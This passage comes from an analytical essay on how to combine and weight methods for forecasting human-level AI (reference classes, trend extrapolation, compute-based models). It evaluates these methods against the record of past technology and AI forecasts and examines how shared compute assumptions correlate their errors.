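Kokotajlo also criticized a common way of combining forecasts, in which the forecaster uses some outside-view methods, adds inside-view methods if she feels expert enough, and chooses the weights by intuition. He wrote that Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, did not advise this and that it was not the lesson of the forecasting tournaments. He admitted that he had done it himself.

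A weight of 60 percent on "the outside view" could therefore mean many different things. Suppose a forecaster splits that weight equally between a base rate that gives HLMI a 17 percent chance by 2050 and a feeling that the idea is too strange, which she translates into 2 percent. Her outside-view estimate is the average, 9.5 percent. Someone who hears only that she trusts the outside view may think that a record of past projects supports that estimate.

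Some people defend "outside view" as a broad label for base rates, trends and deference to experts. They argue that most people rely too much on their own causal stories, that all these methods help them avoid this, and that people who stopped praising the outside view might go back to something worse. This may be good advice for people in general, but someone who is already writing down numerical weights can easily list the methods separately.

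### How long to trust a trend

In the 2021 exchange, Christiano expected AI to improve fairly continuously, while Yudkowsky expected something like a phase transition near human level, according to the summary in *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*. Christiano reasoned that many people work on a technology when it is obviously valuable, and that most progress is gradual in fields with a lot of people and money. He thought there were good arguments for treating nuclear weapons as an exception, but he had seen no comparable argument for AI.

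Christiano was far from certain. He gave about a 30 percent chance to world output doubling in one year without first doubling over a four-year period, and 10 to 20 percent to the more abrupt change that Yudkowsky imagined. He had first described that one-year doubling as more abrupt than anything in the historical record. He accepted that this was wrong after someone pointed to estimates in which growth had accelerated that sharply twice around the beginning of farming, although he doubted the estimates.

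One critic argued that trends are a poor guide when a qualitatively new idea arrives. Christiano answered that a new method usually starts out worse than the old one, and that in important fields people notice it and invest in it well before it takes the lead, so forecasters can track its progress early. He gave solar power, digital computers and deep learning as examples. He thought it unlikely that AI would look fairly different within five years but reasonably likely within 20. The critic agreed that the next year was predictable, but would not have been very surprised by a new kind of AI within a decade. They roughly agreed about short extrapolations, and neither gave much reason to trust a trend for 30 years.

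Yudkowsky had already argued in 2008 that whether a trend can be extrapolated depends more on whether its causes stay the same than on how many years ahead it is extended. His example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which human engineers produced while thinking at human speed. He was content to extend the trend from 2008 to 2015, but he expected the pace to change if machines that thought a million times faster took over the engineering.

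He compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. At 5 percent a year for 40 years, an investor who sets the interest aside ends up with three times the original sum. A second investor who continuously reinvests it at the same rate ends up with $e^{0.05 \times 40}$, or about 7.4 times the original sum. Someone who had seen only the first investor's returns could not predict the second investor's by extrapolating from them.

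But a trend can survive a change in its causes. One reader pointed out that computers were already helping to design chips in 2008. Each generation of chips posed harder problems, so engineers needed more help from machines just to keep the doubling time the same. In that reader's view, people who had simply followed the graph had done better than those who bet against it.

The trend in time horizons could slow down, because the growth in spending and reinforcement learning that has driven it can't continue at the recent rate for long. It could also speed up if AI helps with research. Extrapolating the trend to a horizon of one work-year assumes that these effects will roughly cancel out for about 20 months. AI revenue would have to keep growing at its current rate for about five years to match the world economy, so a forecaster can reasonably trust the first extrapolation more than the second,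 whatever she thinks of trends in general.

### Mixing the methods

Holden Karnofsky's *“Most Important Century” Series* argues that the 21st century could be the most important ever for humanity, most likely because advanced AI could cause explosive growth and scientific progress. A sceptic might say that such an extraordinary claim needs overwhelming evidence. In one of his essays, Karnofsky asks how heavy this burden of proof is.

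The amount of evidence a forecast needs depends heavily on the starting probability. A sceptic might assume that transformative AI arrives in only one of the roughly 100 centuries since farming began, and that this century is no more likely than the others, which gives a starting probability of 1 percent. To get from there to Karnofsky's estimate of about two-thirds by 2100, the sceptic needs evidence that is about 200 times as likely if transformative AI is coming this century as if it isn't. Someone who starts from Davidson's 20 percent needs evidence only eight times as likely.

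Karnofsky thought this century was already unusual because the economy has been growing much faster than it did for most of history. That is a good reason not to treat it as a century drawn at random, but it doesn't settle how much the evidence about AI should change the forecast. For that, he drew on several methods, including Cotra's and Davidson's. According to Epoch AI, he put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at more than 10 percent. He didn't derive his estimates from a formula, so readers can't tell how much weight he gave each method or recalculate the result when one of them changes.

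Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong results in forecasting contests, moved its AI forecast much earlier within a few months, and Epoch AI thought a large part of the change came from a shift away from outside-view models and towards inside-view ones. Eight members forecast when an AI would pass a demanding Turing test, in which it has to match a person from the top 5 percent who can consult experts. Their first report came out in September 2022. In the update a few months later, they gave a 28 percent chance by 2030 and 60 percent by 2050, with a median of 2043.

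Reweighting published models could not have produced the new forecast. Davidson's model gives an 11 percent chance by 2050 and Cotra's gives 47 percent. Weighting them equally gives 29 percent, putting 80 percent of the weight on Cotra's gives 40 percent, and no mixture of the two gives more than 47 percent. Part of the difference may arise because passing a Turing test and transforming the economy are different milestones. The rest must come from evidence or judgment outside these models. Epoch AI suspected that the other forecasts by individuals and groups, most of which predicted earlier dates than the explicit models, also relied on such evidence or judgment.

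The forecasters may have had good reasons to shift. Davidson's calculation doesn't account for how capable AI has become, so a run of impressive results is a reason to rely on it less. The forecasters' success in contests is some evidence that they judge such things well, but those contests mostly involved questions that resolve much sooner. Their change of mind is a reason to look at their arguments, but it can't show that inside-view models are more accurate over decades.

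### The case against any number

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They considered three ways to estimate a probability. An inductive estimate uses the frequency of similar events, as an insurer does with car accidents, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. A deductive estimate needs a well-tested theory, like the physics that astronomers use to predict an asteroid's path, and there is no such theory of AI. A subjective estimate depends on the forecaster's judgment, and nobody can check how good that judgment is for such rare events.

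The first two objections apply almost unchanged to forecasts of dates. Human-level AI has no close precedents, and there is no theory of how much compute it needs. But forecasters do have measurements over time of computing prices, spending and test performance, whereas they have no such series leading up to extinction.

The objection to subjective estimates is weaker for dates because forecasters can practise on nearer milestones whose probabilities are not tiny. Suppose one forecaster gives every question in a set a 60 percent probability, another gives 20 percent, and 60 percent is correct. Ten independent questions will usually provide strong evidence for the first forecaster. If the estimates are 1 percent and 0.1 percent, and 1 percent is correct, equally strong evidence takes about 270 questions. Forecasts of next year's AI performance mostly involve probabilities like those in the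 first example, but estimates of extinction may involve probabilities as small as those in the second.

Success in forecasting near milestones may not carry over to a date in 2045. It also doesn't help with the last step, from the measured skills to human-level AI, which has never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust precise weights and narrow distributions, but a weaker reason to give no dates at all, because someone deciding whether to fund fifteen years of research will act on some assumption about timing even if she refuses to state a probability.

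### What would make the weights converge

Forecasts by analogy depend more on the kind of reference class than on the exact cases in it. Among forecasters who use ambitious technical projects as the class, adding or removing one project changes the probability of HLMI by 2050 by only a few percentage points. Their estimates differ far more from those of someone who uses failed prophecies or the origin of life. The two sides could narrow that gap by agreeing on which features make a case relevant before looking at any outcomes, and then including every case with those features, whether it succeeded or failed. If several classes still seemed reasonable and gave very different answers, everyone would have grounds to give analogies less weight.

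People who disagree about trends would have to name the causes behind them and say when they expect those causes to change. Two forecasters might both expect that, until 2029, spending will keep growing and AI will have little effect on the pace of research. They should then trust the same extrapolations up to 2029, even if one expects progress to plateau afterwards and the other expects it to accelerate sharply. A single weight for trend extrapolation hides this agreement, so it makes more sense to give trends a high weight for the next few years and a lower one later.

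The weight of a gears-level model depends on how likely it is to include everything important. Let $c$ be that probability, $P_m$ the model's chance of human-level AI by some date, and $P_o$ the forecaster's estimate if the model has left out something important. Her overall estimate is

$$P = cP_m + (1-c)P_o.$$

If a model gives an 80 percent chance of human-level AI by 2040 and a forecaster would otherwise say 20 percent, her forecast depends on $c$, the weight she gives the model. A $c$ of 0.9 gives 74 percent, and a $c$ of 0.4 gives 44 percent. Two people who accept every number in the model can therefore still be 30 percentage points apart because they weight it differently.

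Studying the model more closely will not settle $c$, because nobody can list the obstacles and shortcuts she has failed to think of. The best available evidence is how often similar models have left out something important, and those similar models form a reference class. Choosing that class requires a causal judgment about which models are similar, just as grouping AI with farming did. Hanson and Yudkowsky each needed some of the other's method to defend his own, so neither had good grounds for giving the other's method zero weight.

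## What past forecasts show about the methods

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks team left the weights open but suggested basing them on how well similar methods have forecast other technologies, since many of those forecasts have now come true or failed. A method with a good record would get more weight. This requires a large, fairly scored record for each method, and some reason to think that success with other technologies carries over to human-level AI.

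### Trends against expert opinion

Most of the evidence comes from one group of analysts at The Tauri Group, who collected old technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense and checked whether and when each predicted event had happened. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine attributes of about 300 of these forecasts, including the method, the technology and the time horizon. Only the method and time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. But the events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will occur, while quantitative methods work best for predicting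 when.

According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the group then enlarged the sample, extracting 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and verifying 1,055 of them. Six of the eight methods did significantly better than random guessing, and numerical trends again did better than opinion.

Human-level AI may be decades away, so a later study of forecasts looking at least ten years ahead is more relevant. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) took 769 forecasts from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000, covering population, energy, the economy and the environment as well as technology. Mullins verified 435 of them and analysed 423 after removing outliers. Forecasts based on trends, whether numerical or described in words, were more accurate than those based on expert opinion.

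Mullins counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. A ten-year forecast could be off by three years, and a thirty-year forecast by nine. Under this rule, forecasts of more than 20 years did about as well as forecasts of ten. But the permitted error grows with the forecast's length, so even with similar success rates, forecasters can't date distant events as closely as near ones. Applied to AI, the rule would count Cotra's 2020 median of 2052 as a success if the event happened between about 2042 and 2062. A trend forecast made in November 2026 for mid-2028 would have to be right to within six months.

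Mullins found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, and so did Fye and colleagues. The planning fallacy is therefore a poor reason to add years to every technology forecast.

Forecasts about computing have done unusually well. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had in 1967 called very likely. Fewer than half had arrived by the end of the century, but about 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better, but couldn't explain why. The steady fall in the price of computation probably made many of these forecasts easier. It helps less with human-level AI, because the forecaster also has to know what cheaper computation will make possible.

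### Why these results are hard to turn into weights

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who commissioned the 2018 study, came to think that little could be learned from past long-range forecasts. Many are too vague to score. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) cites a 1964 forecast that automation would include "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which could be read to include or exclude a chess computer. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, which makes their accuracy hard to judge. If half of a person's forecasts came true, that is excellent if they claimed 50 percent confidence but poor if they claimed 90 percent.

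Muehlhauser also pointed out that a method can look good because people use it on easy questions. For example, anyone can correctly predict that the world's population will exceed five billion in ten years. A fair test would compare each forecast with a simple baseline for the same question, but such baselines are usually missing. Fye and colleagues and Mullins compared forecasts with random guesses, which Muehlhauser did not find convincing.

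Part of the advantage of trends could come from the questions they are used on. People extrapolate when they have a long series of measurements and ask experts when they don't, and quantities with long series may be easier to predict. Nobody assigned the methods to questions at random, so the studies can't separate the quality of the method from the difficulty of the question. Human-level AI is a mix of both kinds of question, since there are good measurements of compute and test scores but none of how far AI is from human level.

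The studies mainly compare trend extrapolation with expert opinion, so they don't show how gears-level models, analogies and trends compare with one another. An expert's opinion might draw on any of the three, or none. New Space Economy describes a 2002 review of long-term US energy forecasts that offers some evidence about causal models. Forecasters between 1950 and 1980 often underestimated surprises that their models left out, such as the gains in efficiency that followed the oil embargoes of the 1970s. This is a reason to allow for missing causes in a gears-level model, but it doesn't establish how large the allowance should be.

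Even a real difference between two methods is hard to detect. Suppose that one succeeds 50 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. A study needs about 390 independent forecasts from each to have an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Mullins had 423 in total, and they weren't independent, because forecasts in the same report share authors and assumptions. If $n$ forecasts come in groups of $m$, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

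$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasts. With 16 reports, $m$ averages 26. If $\rho$ is 0.2, a guess, the 423 forecasts are worth about 70.

The studies overlap too. Kahn and Wiener's book, the subject of Albright's review, was also among the 16 reports in Mullins's sample. Mullins also worked on the 2013 paper and used methods from the earlier projects. The studies' agreement about trends is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if separate teams had used separate samples.

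### How errors in a trend grow

Simple statistics explain why a good short-range record for trends is a poor guide to long-range accuracy. Suppose that the logarithm of some measure, such as the price of solar panels, changes each year by a constant amount plus a random surprise with standard deviation $K$. A forecaster estimates the constant from the past $m$ years and extends the trend for $\tau$ years. If the surprises are independent, the standard deviation of her error is

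$$K\sqrt{\tau + \tau^2/m}.$$

The first term under the root comes from new surprises. The second comes from a small error in the estimated slope, whose effect grows in proportion to how far ahead the forecast is.

| Years of past data | 2 years ahead | 10 years ahead | 32 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.6 $K$ | 4.9 $K$ | 13.4 $K$ |
| 50 | 1.4 $K$ | 3.5 $K$ | 7.2 $K$ |

With seven years of data, the typical error is about eight times larger at 32 years than at two. Cotra's date was late because of her estimate of algorithmic progress, which relied mainly on a study covering seven years. Her median was 32 years away. METR's series on time horizons also covers about seven years. An extrapolation to 2028 falls near the left of the table's first row, and one to the 2050s falls near the right, where the typical error is much larger.

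The formula assumes that the underlying rate never changes, so real errors can be larger. Hindsight also affects which trends people use as examples. Moore's law and the falling price of solar panels are famous because they continued for decades, and fewer people remember the curves that flattened. A fair test would use trends chosen before anyone knew how they turned out.

### Old dates for human-level AI

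The wiki page *Moore's Law* recounts that in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010. He used the same kind of method as Cotra's biological anchors. His date was too early, while Cotra's now looks too late to many forecasters. Two cases are too few to establish how accurate the method is, but they don't suggest that it always errs in one direction.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. If he is right, it will be hard to tell which method to credit. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) point out in *How We’re Predicting AI* that Kurzweil groups AI with evolution and earlier technologies, builds a causal model, and uses Moore's law as one of its main inputs. His wider record also depends partly on who scores it. By his own count, 78 percent of his predictions were exactly right and 3 percent were wrong.

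Armstrong and Sotala studied 95 predictions made since 1950 of when human-level AI would arrive, and reduced each to a single year. About a third put it 16 to 25 years away. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern, which suggests that forecasters had long favored that range.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts', a claim that Sarma and colleagues repeated in 2026. The result came from a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the column they took to mark experts really marked predictions that rested on expert authority, so Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was a mistake, and when Armstrong sorted the predictions again, differences appeared. Researchers working on AGI put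 human-level AI 10 to 25 years away in 54 percent of their predictions, compared with 27 percent for other AI researchers. The data are sparse, and every group except a miscellaneous one still favored 10 to 25 years.

The misread column can't give a success rate for each method, which would have been very useful for setting weights. Its categories included causal models, non-causal models such as trends, and the outside view, which are close to the three methods. But 62 of the 95 predictions rested on expert authority, and the other 33 were spread over seven categories, including philosophical arguments and cases where nobody could tell how the forecaster had reached the date. That leaves too few predictions to calculate a rate by method, and no prediction could have succeeded yet.

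Counting failures would also be unfair to forecasts of early dates. Moravec's date has passed, but a median date of 2140 from an analogy won't pass for more than a century. Scoring the probability that each forecaster gave to what has happened so far is fairer. Suppose that in 2006 one forecaster gave human-level AI a 30 percent chance by 2026 and another gave it 5 percent. The first gave the actual outcome 70 percent and the second gave it 95 percent, so twenty years without human-level AI favour the second by a factor of only about 1.4.

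Because so few forecasts could be scored, Armstrong and Sotala proposed testing models against imaginary histories. The forecaster changes something the model ignores and asks whether its result would still hold. They thought Moore's law did fairly well, since it seemed to need little more than a market economy and no major catastrophe. Hanson's growth modes did worse. If the Industrial Revolution depended on some historical accident, its date could easily have been different, which would conflict with a model that treats the date as part of a pattern. The test can expose a hidden assumption, but the forecaster still has to judge how plausible that assumption is.

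### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Short-range forecasts of AI progress have a much better record to examine. Epoch AI analysed a survey by the AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of them thought HLMI would arrive by 2030, so they expected faster AI progress than most people. The table compares their median forecasts with the results.

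| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research engineering) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 40% | 41% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | \$16 billion | \$30.4 billion |

The benchmark forecasts were accurate overall, though some of the accuracy was luck. During the survey, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 percent to about 25 percent. The median forecast was about 30 percent below the final result before the announcement and about 10 percent above it afterwards. Combined, the forecasts were almost exactly right because these errors offset each other. Forecasters did worst on revenue, which grew almost fivefold in a year. They could also give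 ranges that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer, but only 58 percent of the revenue ranges did.

Many forecasters outside this group expected slower progress. Benjamin Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, later compared forecasts from several groups with about 18 months of results (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He found that superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and a forecaster who assumed that what they expected in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well. Most forecasters expected METR's 80 percent time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it got there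 in April.

Todd was arguing for a position, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. But an analysis for Open Philanthropy of an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, which offered money for accuracy, also found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks. However, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey of AI researchers and judged the researchers' forecasts "just right".

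Todd's comparison ranks people, and only indirectly their methods. Superforecasters often start from base rates, so their poor result could be evidence against analogies, but it could equally reflect how little many of them knew about AI. Todd's explanation of his own errors is more informative. In August 2025, he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32 percent at the end of 2026. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Todd explains that progress had sped up in 2024, and that he had often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one because he didn't know whether the faster pace would last.

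Cotra did much the same in January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours because recent progress might be faster than that trend, and gave 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. By March, after METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, she thought her forecast was much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours.

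Going from five hours to 24 within a year requires a doubling every 5.3 months, and reaching 100 requires one every 2.8 months. METR's November estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time implies about 50 hours, so Cotra's first forecast looks too low and her revision too high. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks by then. Cotra had come third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey, yet within two months she no longer believed her next forecast, so a good record over one year is weak evidence of accuracy even in the following year.

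### The grade for AI 2027

One test comes from AI 2027, a detailed scenario that combined trends with a model of AI speeding up research. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), grading their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress on its quantitative measures had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. In July 2026, a preliminary update with more data raised the estimate to about 75 percent.

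The scenario appeared in April 2025. In it, AI automates all coding at the start of 2027 and reaches superintelligence at the end of that year, 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65 percent of that pace, the intervals become 32 and 51 months, and the same events run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75 percent, they run from August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in compute and research staff to slow, so they moved their adjusted dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

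The grade depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the predictions. Averaging over categories, which they preferred, gave 58 to 66 percent, while individual predictions had a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. The grade for METR's 80 percent time horizon depends on which curve counts as the prediction. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central path from their model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they had mistakenly published. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, while SWE-bench Verified scores and the speedup of AI research were behind it.

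The scenario was too fast by a quarter or a third, but it still did better than most forecasts from early 2025. The predictions graded so far cover only the period before AI does most of the research. The rapid progress in the scenario's last year depends on AI doing that research, so the pace measured up to mid-2026 can't test that part of the forecast.

### From benchmarks to human-level AI

A forecast of human-level AI adds the time until AI reaches some measured level to the time from that level to human-level AI. Suppose two forecasters both expect AI to reach a time horizon of one work-year in mid-2028, but one expects human-level AI a year later and the other expects it in 2048. Every benchmark forecast they make until mid-2028 could be identical, so scoring those forecasts could not show whose date for human-level AI is more accurate.

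The AI Digest survey included people who disagreed in this way. Epoch AI found that forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about the same on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but a difference that size could easily arise by chance ($p = 0.39$). Epoch AI cites Eli Lifland, who expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who expected it to take decades. Their forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about how much benchmarks reveal.

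Mathematics is a rare case in which AI has gone from solving benchmark problems to making original discoveries, and the gap between the two turned out to be small. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues describe, a quarter of the experts still gave AI at most a 30 percent chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd reports that OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of these problems in September 2026, and that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7 percent, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making original discoveries.

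That is strong evidence against those forecasts, but mathematics may be a special case because its answers are easy to check. Naam's comparison suggests a much larger gap in ordinary work. Selection also matters, because in 2026 a forecast for 2054 can be proved too late but not too early. A list of milestones that AI passed decades ahead of forecast will therefore always make forecasters look too cautious. Todd also notes that he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

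### The weights that the record supports

For measured abilities over the next year or two, the record clearly favours trend extrapolation. Trends did better than opinion in the studies of other technologies, and many of the AI forecasts that went wrong did so because the forecaster expected progress to slow. A forecaster who starts with equal weights and judges trends to be five times as reliable as either alternative at this range would give trends 71 percent of the weight, and gears-level models and analogies 14 percent each. The factor of five is a judgment, but it seems reasonable for next year's benchmark scores.

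The same record supports only a slight preference for trends when the question is the date of human-level AI. Forecast errors grow with the time horizon, and no past forecasts test the step from benchmarks to human-level AI. Giving trends 1.5 times the weight of each other method would put 43 percent of the weight on trends and 29 percent on each of the other two. If trends imply an 80 percent chance by 2050, a gears-level model 60 percent and an analogy 17 percent, the weighted average rises from 52 percent with equal weights to 56 percent. The record of past forecasts therefore hardly changes the answer, and a forecaster who gives trends 90 percent of the weight for 2050 needs other reasons for doing so.

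Past forecasts are even less help in choosing between gears-level models and analogies. Forecasters can at least check a gears-level model's inputs each year, such as spending and the price of computation. An analogy like Davidson's yields no predictions about benchmarks, so scoring forecasts for 2027 or 2028 would not test it much either. To build a record for analogies, someone would have to apply them to many other unfinished technologies, publish the probabilities, and wait for the outcomes.

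## Shared inputs and correlated errors

Averaging several forecasting methods helps when their errors partly cancel. But if all the methods rely on the same overestimate of future computing budgets, they will all predict human-level AI too early, and averaging won't correct the error. Correlated errors therefore affect how much weight each method deserves and how much confidence to place in the combined forecast.

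### Compute in all three methods

All three methods in the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project use the hardware module's estimate of available compute, which is the likely budget divided by the price of compute. The budget starts at the cost of the most expensive AI project so far, rises quickly for an uncertain number of years, and then usually grows with the world economy. If companies race to build HLMI, the budget rises to a share of world output similar to what technology firms spend on research. If a government starts a project on the scale of the Apollo program, it reaches about 1 percent of the richest country's output, or roughly \$300 billion for the United States today.

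The amount of computation a dollar buys grows steadily until chipmakers can no longer fit more transistors onto flat silicon chips. It then grows at a new rate, and each year there is some chance that growth ends. Forecasters disagree widely about the new rate. There may also be a physical limit, because erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, although computers that avoid erasing information might get around this.

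Available compute is a direct input to gears-level models, but it strongly affects analogies and trend extrapolation only if hardware progress is the main driver of algorithmic progress. In that case, the project's analogies count doublings of compute instead of years, and its extrapolations plot AI progress against the logarithm of compute instead of time.

Suppose a human-level system needs six orders of magnitude more compute than the largest project has now. If compute grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, or about fourfold, the wait is 10 years. At 0.4 orders a year, or 2.5-fold, it is 15 years. The table shows other estimates under the same slowdown, assuming that the time horizon doubles every seven months when compute grows by 0.6 orders a year, and that its growth slows in proportion to compute growth. The analogy is with nuclear energy, the internet and a cure for cancer, and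 its waits are measured from the end of 2026 to the median date.

| Estimate | Years at 0.6 orders a year | Years at 0.4 orders a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gears-level model with a gap of six orders of magnitude | 10 | 15 |
| Time horizon from 12 hours to a work-year | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| Analogy counted in doublings of compute | 57 | 86 |
| Analogy counted in calendar years | 114 | 114 |

The predicted waits differ widely, but every one that depends on compute grows by half. A forecaster who overestimates the growth of compute makes the same proportional error in all three methods. Only the analogy counted in calendar years is unaffected.

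Over the next decade, compute growth depends more on budgets than on the price of computation. Physical compute has recently grown 3.6-fold a year, or 0.56 orders of magnitude. If a dollar buys 1.3 times more computation each year, falling prices account for only 0.11 orders of magnitude, and higher spending and longer training runs account for the rest. If budgets grew only as fast as an economy growing by 3 percent a year, and training runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow by about 0.13 orders of magnitude a year. Growth of six orders of magnitude would then take 47 years instead of 11.

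Forecasts can also influence budgets. Sarma and colleagues point out that early dates attract money and talent, which may speed up development. Moore's law similarly began as an observation and became a target that chipmakers planned around. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". If early forecasts of human-level AI help attract funding for more compute, all the compute-based methods will give earlier dates, and their agreement will partly be a result of previous forecasts.

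### Whether better algorithms depend on more compute

The methods are more closely linked if algorithmic progress itself depends on compute. Suppose physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows by 1.03 orders of magnitude a year and closes a gap of six orders of magnitude in 5.8 years. If the growth of physical compute, measured in orders of magnitude, falls by a third and algorithms keep improving as before, closing the gap takes 7.1 years. If algorithmic progress also slows by a third, closing it takes 8.7 years.

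Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that algorithmic progress would slow, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need compute. Their model can be written as

$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_C + \kappa\, g_E),$$

where $g_Y$, $g_C$ and $g_E$ are the growth rates of the time horizon, of compute for training and of compute for experiments. The number $\gamma$ measures how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute, and $\kappa$ measures how strongly algorithmic progress responds to experiments. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate halves the growth of the horizon.

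They applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50 percent success then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent success, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. Adding human researchers to the model changes little. If the number of researchers keeps growing at its usual rate, halving the growth of compute slows the horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50.

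The model leaves out the possibility that AI could do research well enough to improve algorithms quickly without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues also tested only part of the model. In two families of open models, they found that the logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but flattened somewhat at the high end. They don't consider this result decisive, and it provides little evidence on whether experiments drive algorithmic progress.

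*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence that compute and algorithms are linked. Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of that period and found that those innovations explained less than a tenfold gain. They estimated from other research that the remaining innovations added less than another tenfold gain at that scale.

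Much of the missing gain seems to appear only in larger models. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than an older design to reach one level of performance, but 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this pattern to the compute used in 2023, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for 88 percent of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Some of the yearly progress that forecasters attribute to algorithms may therefore come from growth in compute. However, the extrapolation is long, because their largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters.

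Even if these results hold at larger scales, algorithmic progress might not slow when compute does. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that scaling up compute may have led researchers to develop algorithms that work best at large scale. If compute stopped growing, they might look for and find improvements that work at a fixed scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many benchmarks on a single scale of capability, assumes in its main estimate that better algorithms help equally at every scale of compute. It acknowledges that the gains could depend on scale but leaves a direct test to later work. Forecasters therefore don't know how strongly compute links the methods, even when they agree on how fast it will grow.

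### Beliefs about intelligence

Several methods also rely on a belief about how hard it is to make a mind slightly more intelligent once it is near the human level. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project estimates this from human evolution, the brain, the growth of human culture, machine learning and the longer history of AI. For example, if intelligence rose quickly during human evolution without much stronger selection for it, further gains may be fairly easy.

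In the project's gears-level model, a user who thinks gains near the human level are easy puts more weight on the lower compute anchors. She also expects researchers to need less specialized training data and to find the software for some routes, such as those based on cognitive science, easier to write. The same belief affects trend extrapolation, because if these gains are easy, benchmark scores are more likely to keep rising past the human level instead of stalling just below it.

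Suppose a gears-level model gives 2038 if gains are easy and 2058 if they are hard, while a trend gives 2032 and 2042. A forecaster who thinks the two cases equally likely might report the midpoints, 2048 and 2037. Both forecasts will probably be too late if gains are easy and too early if they are hard. Combining the methods separately for each case, and then weighting the cases by their probabilities, is safer because the combined forecast keeps the uncertainty that the two methods share.

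The project's method for estimating this belief can also count evidence twice. It uses a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies the strengths of the clues as if they were independent once we know whether gains are easy. Suppose the small size of the human genome and the uniform structure of the cortex are each three times as likely if gains are easy as if they are hard. The classifier would then move even odds to 9 to 1, or 90 percent. But both clues may reflect the same fact, that the brain has a simple design. If the second clue adds nothing to the first, the odds should be only 3 to 1, or 75 percent.

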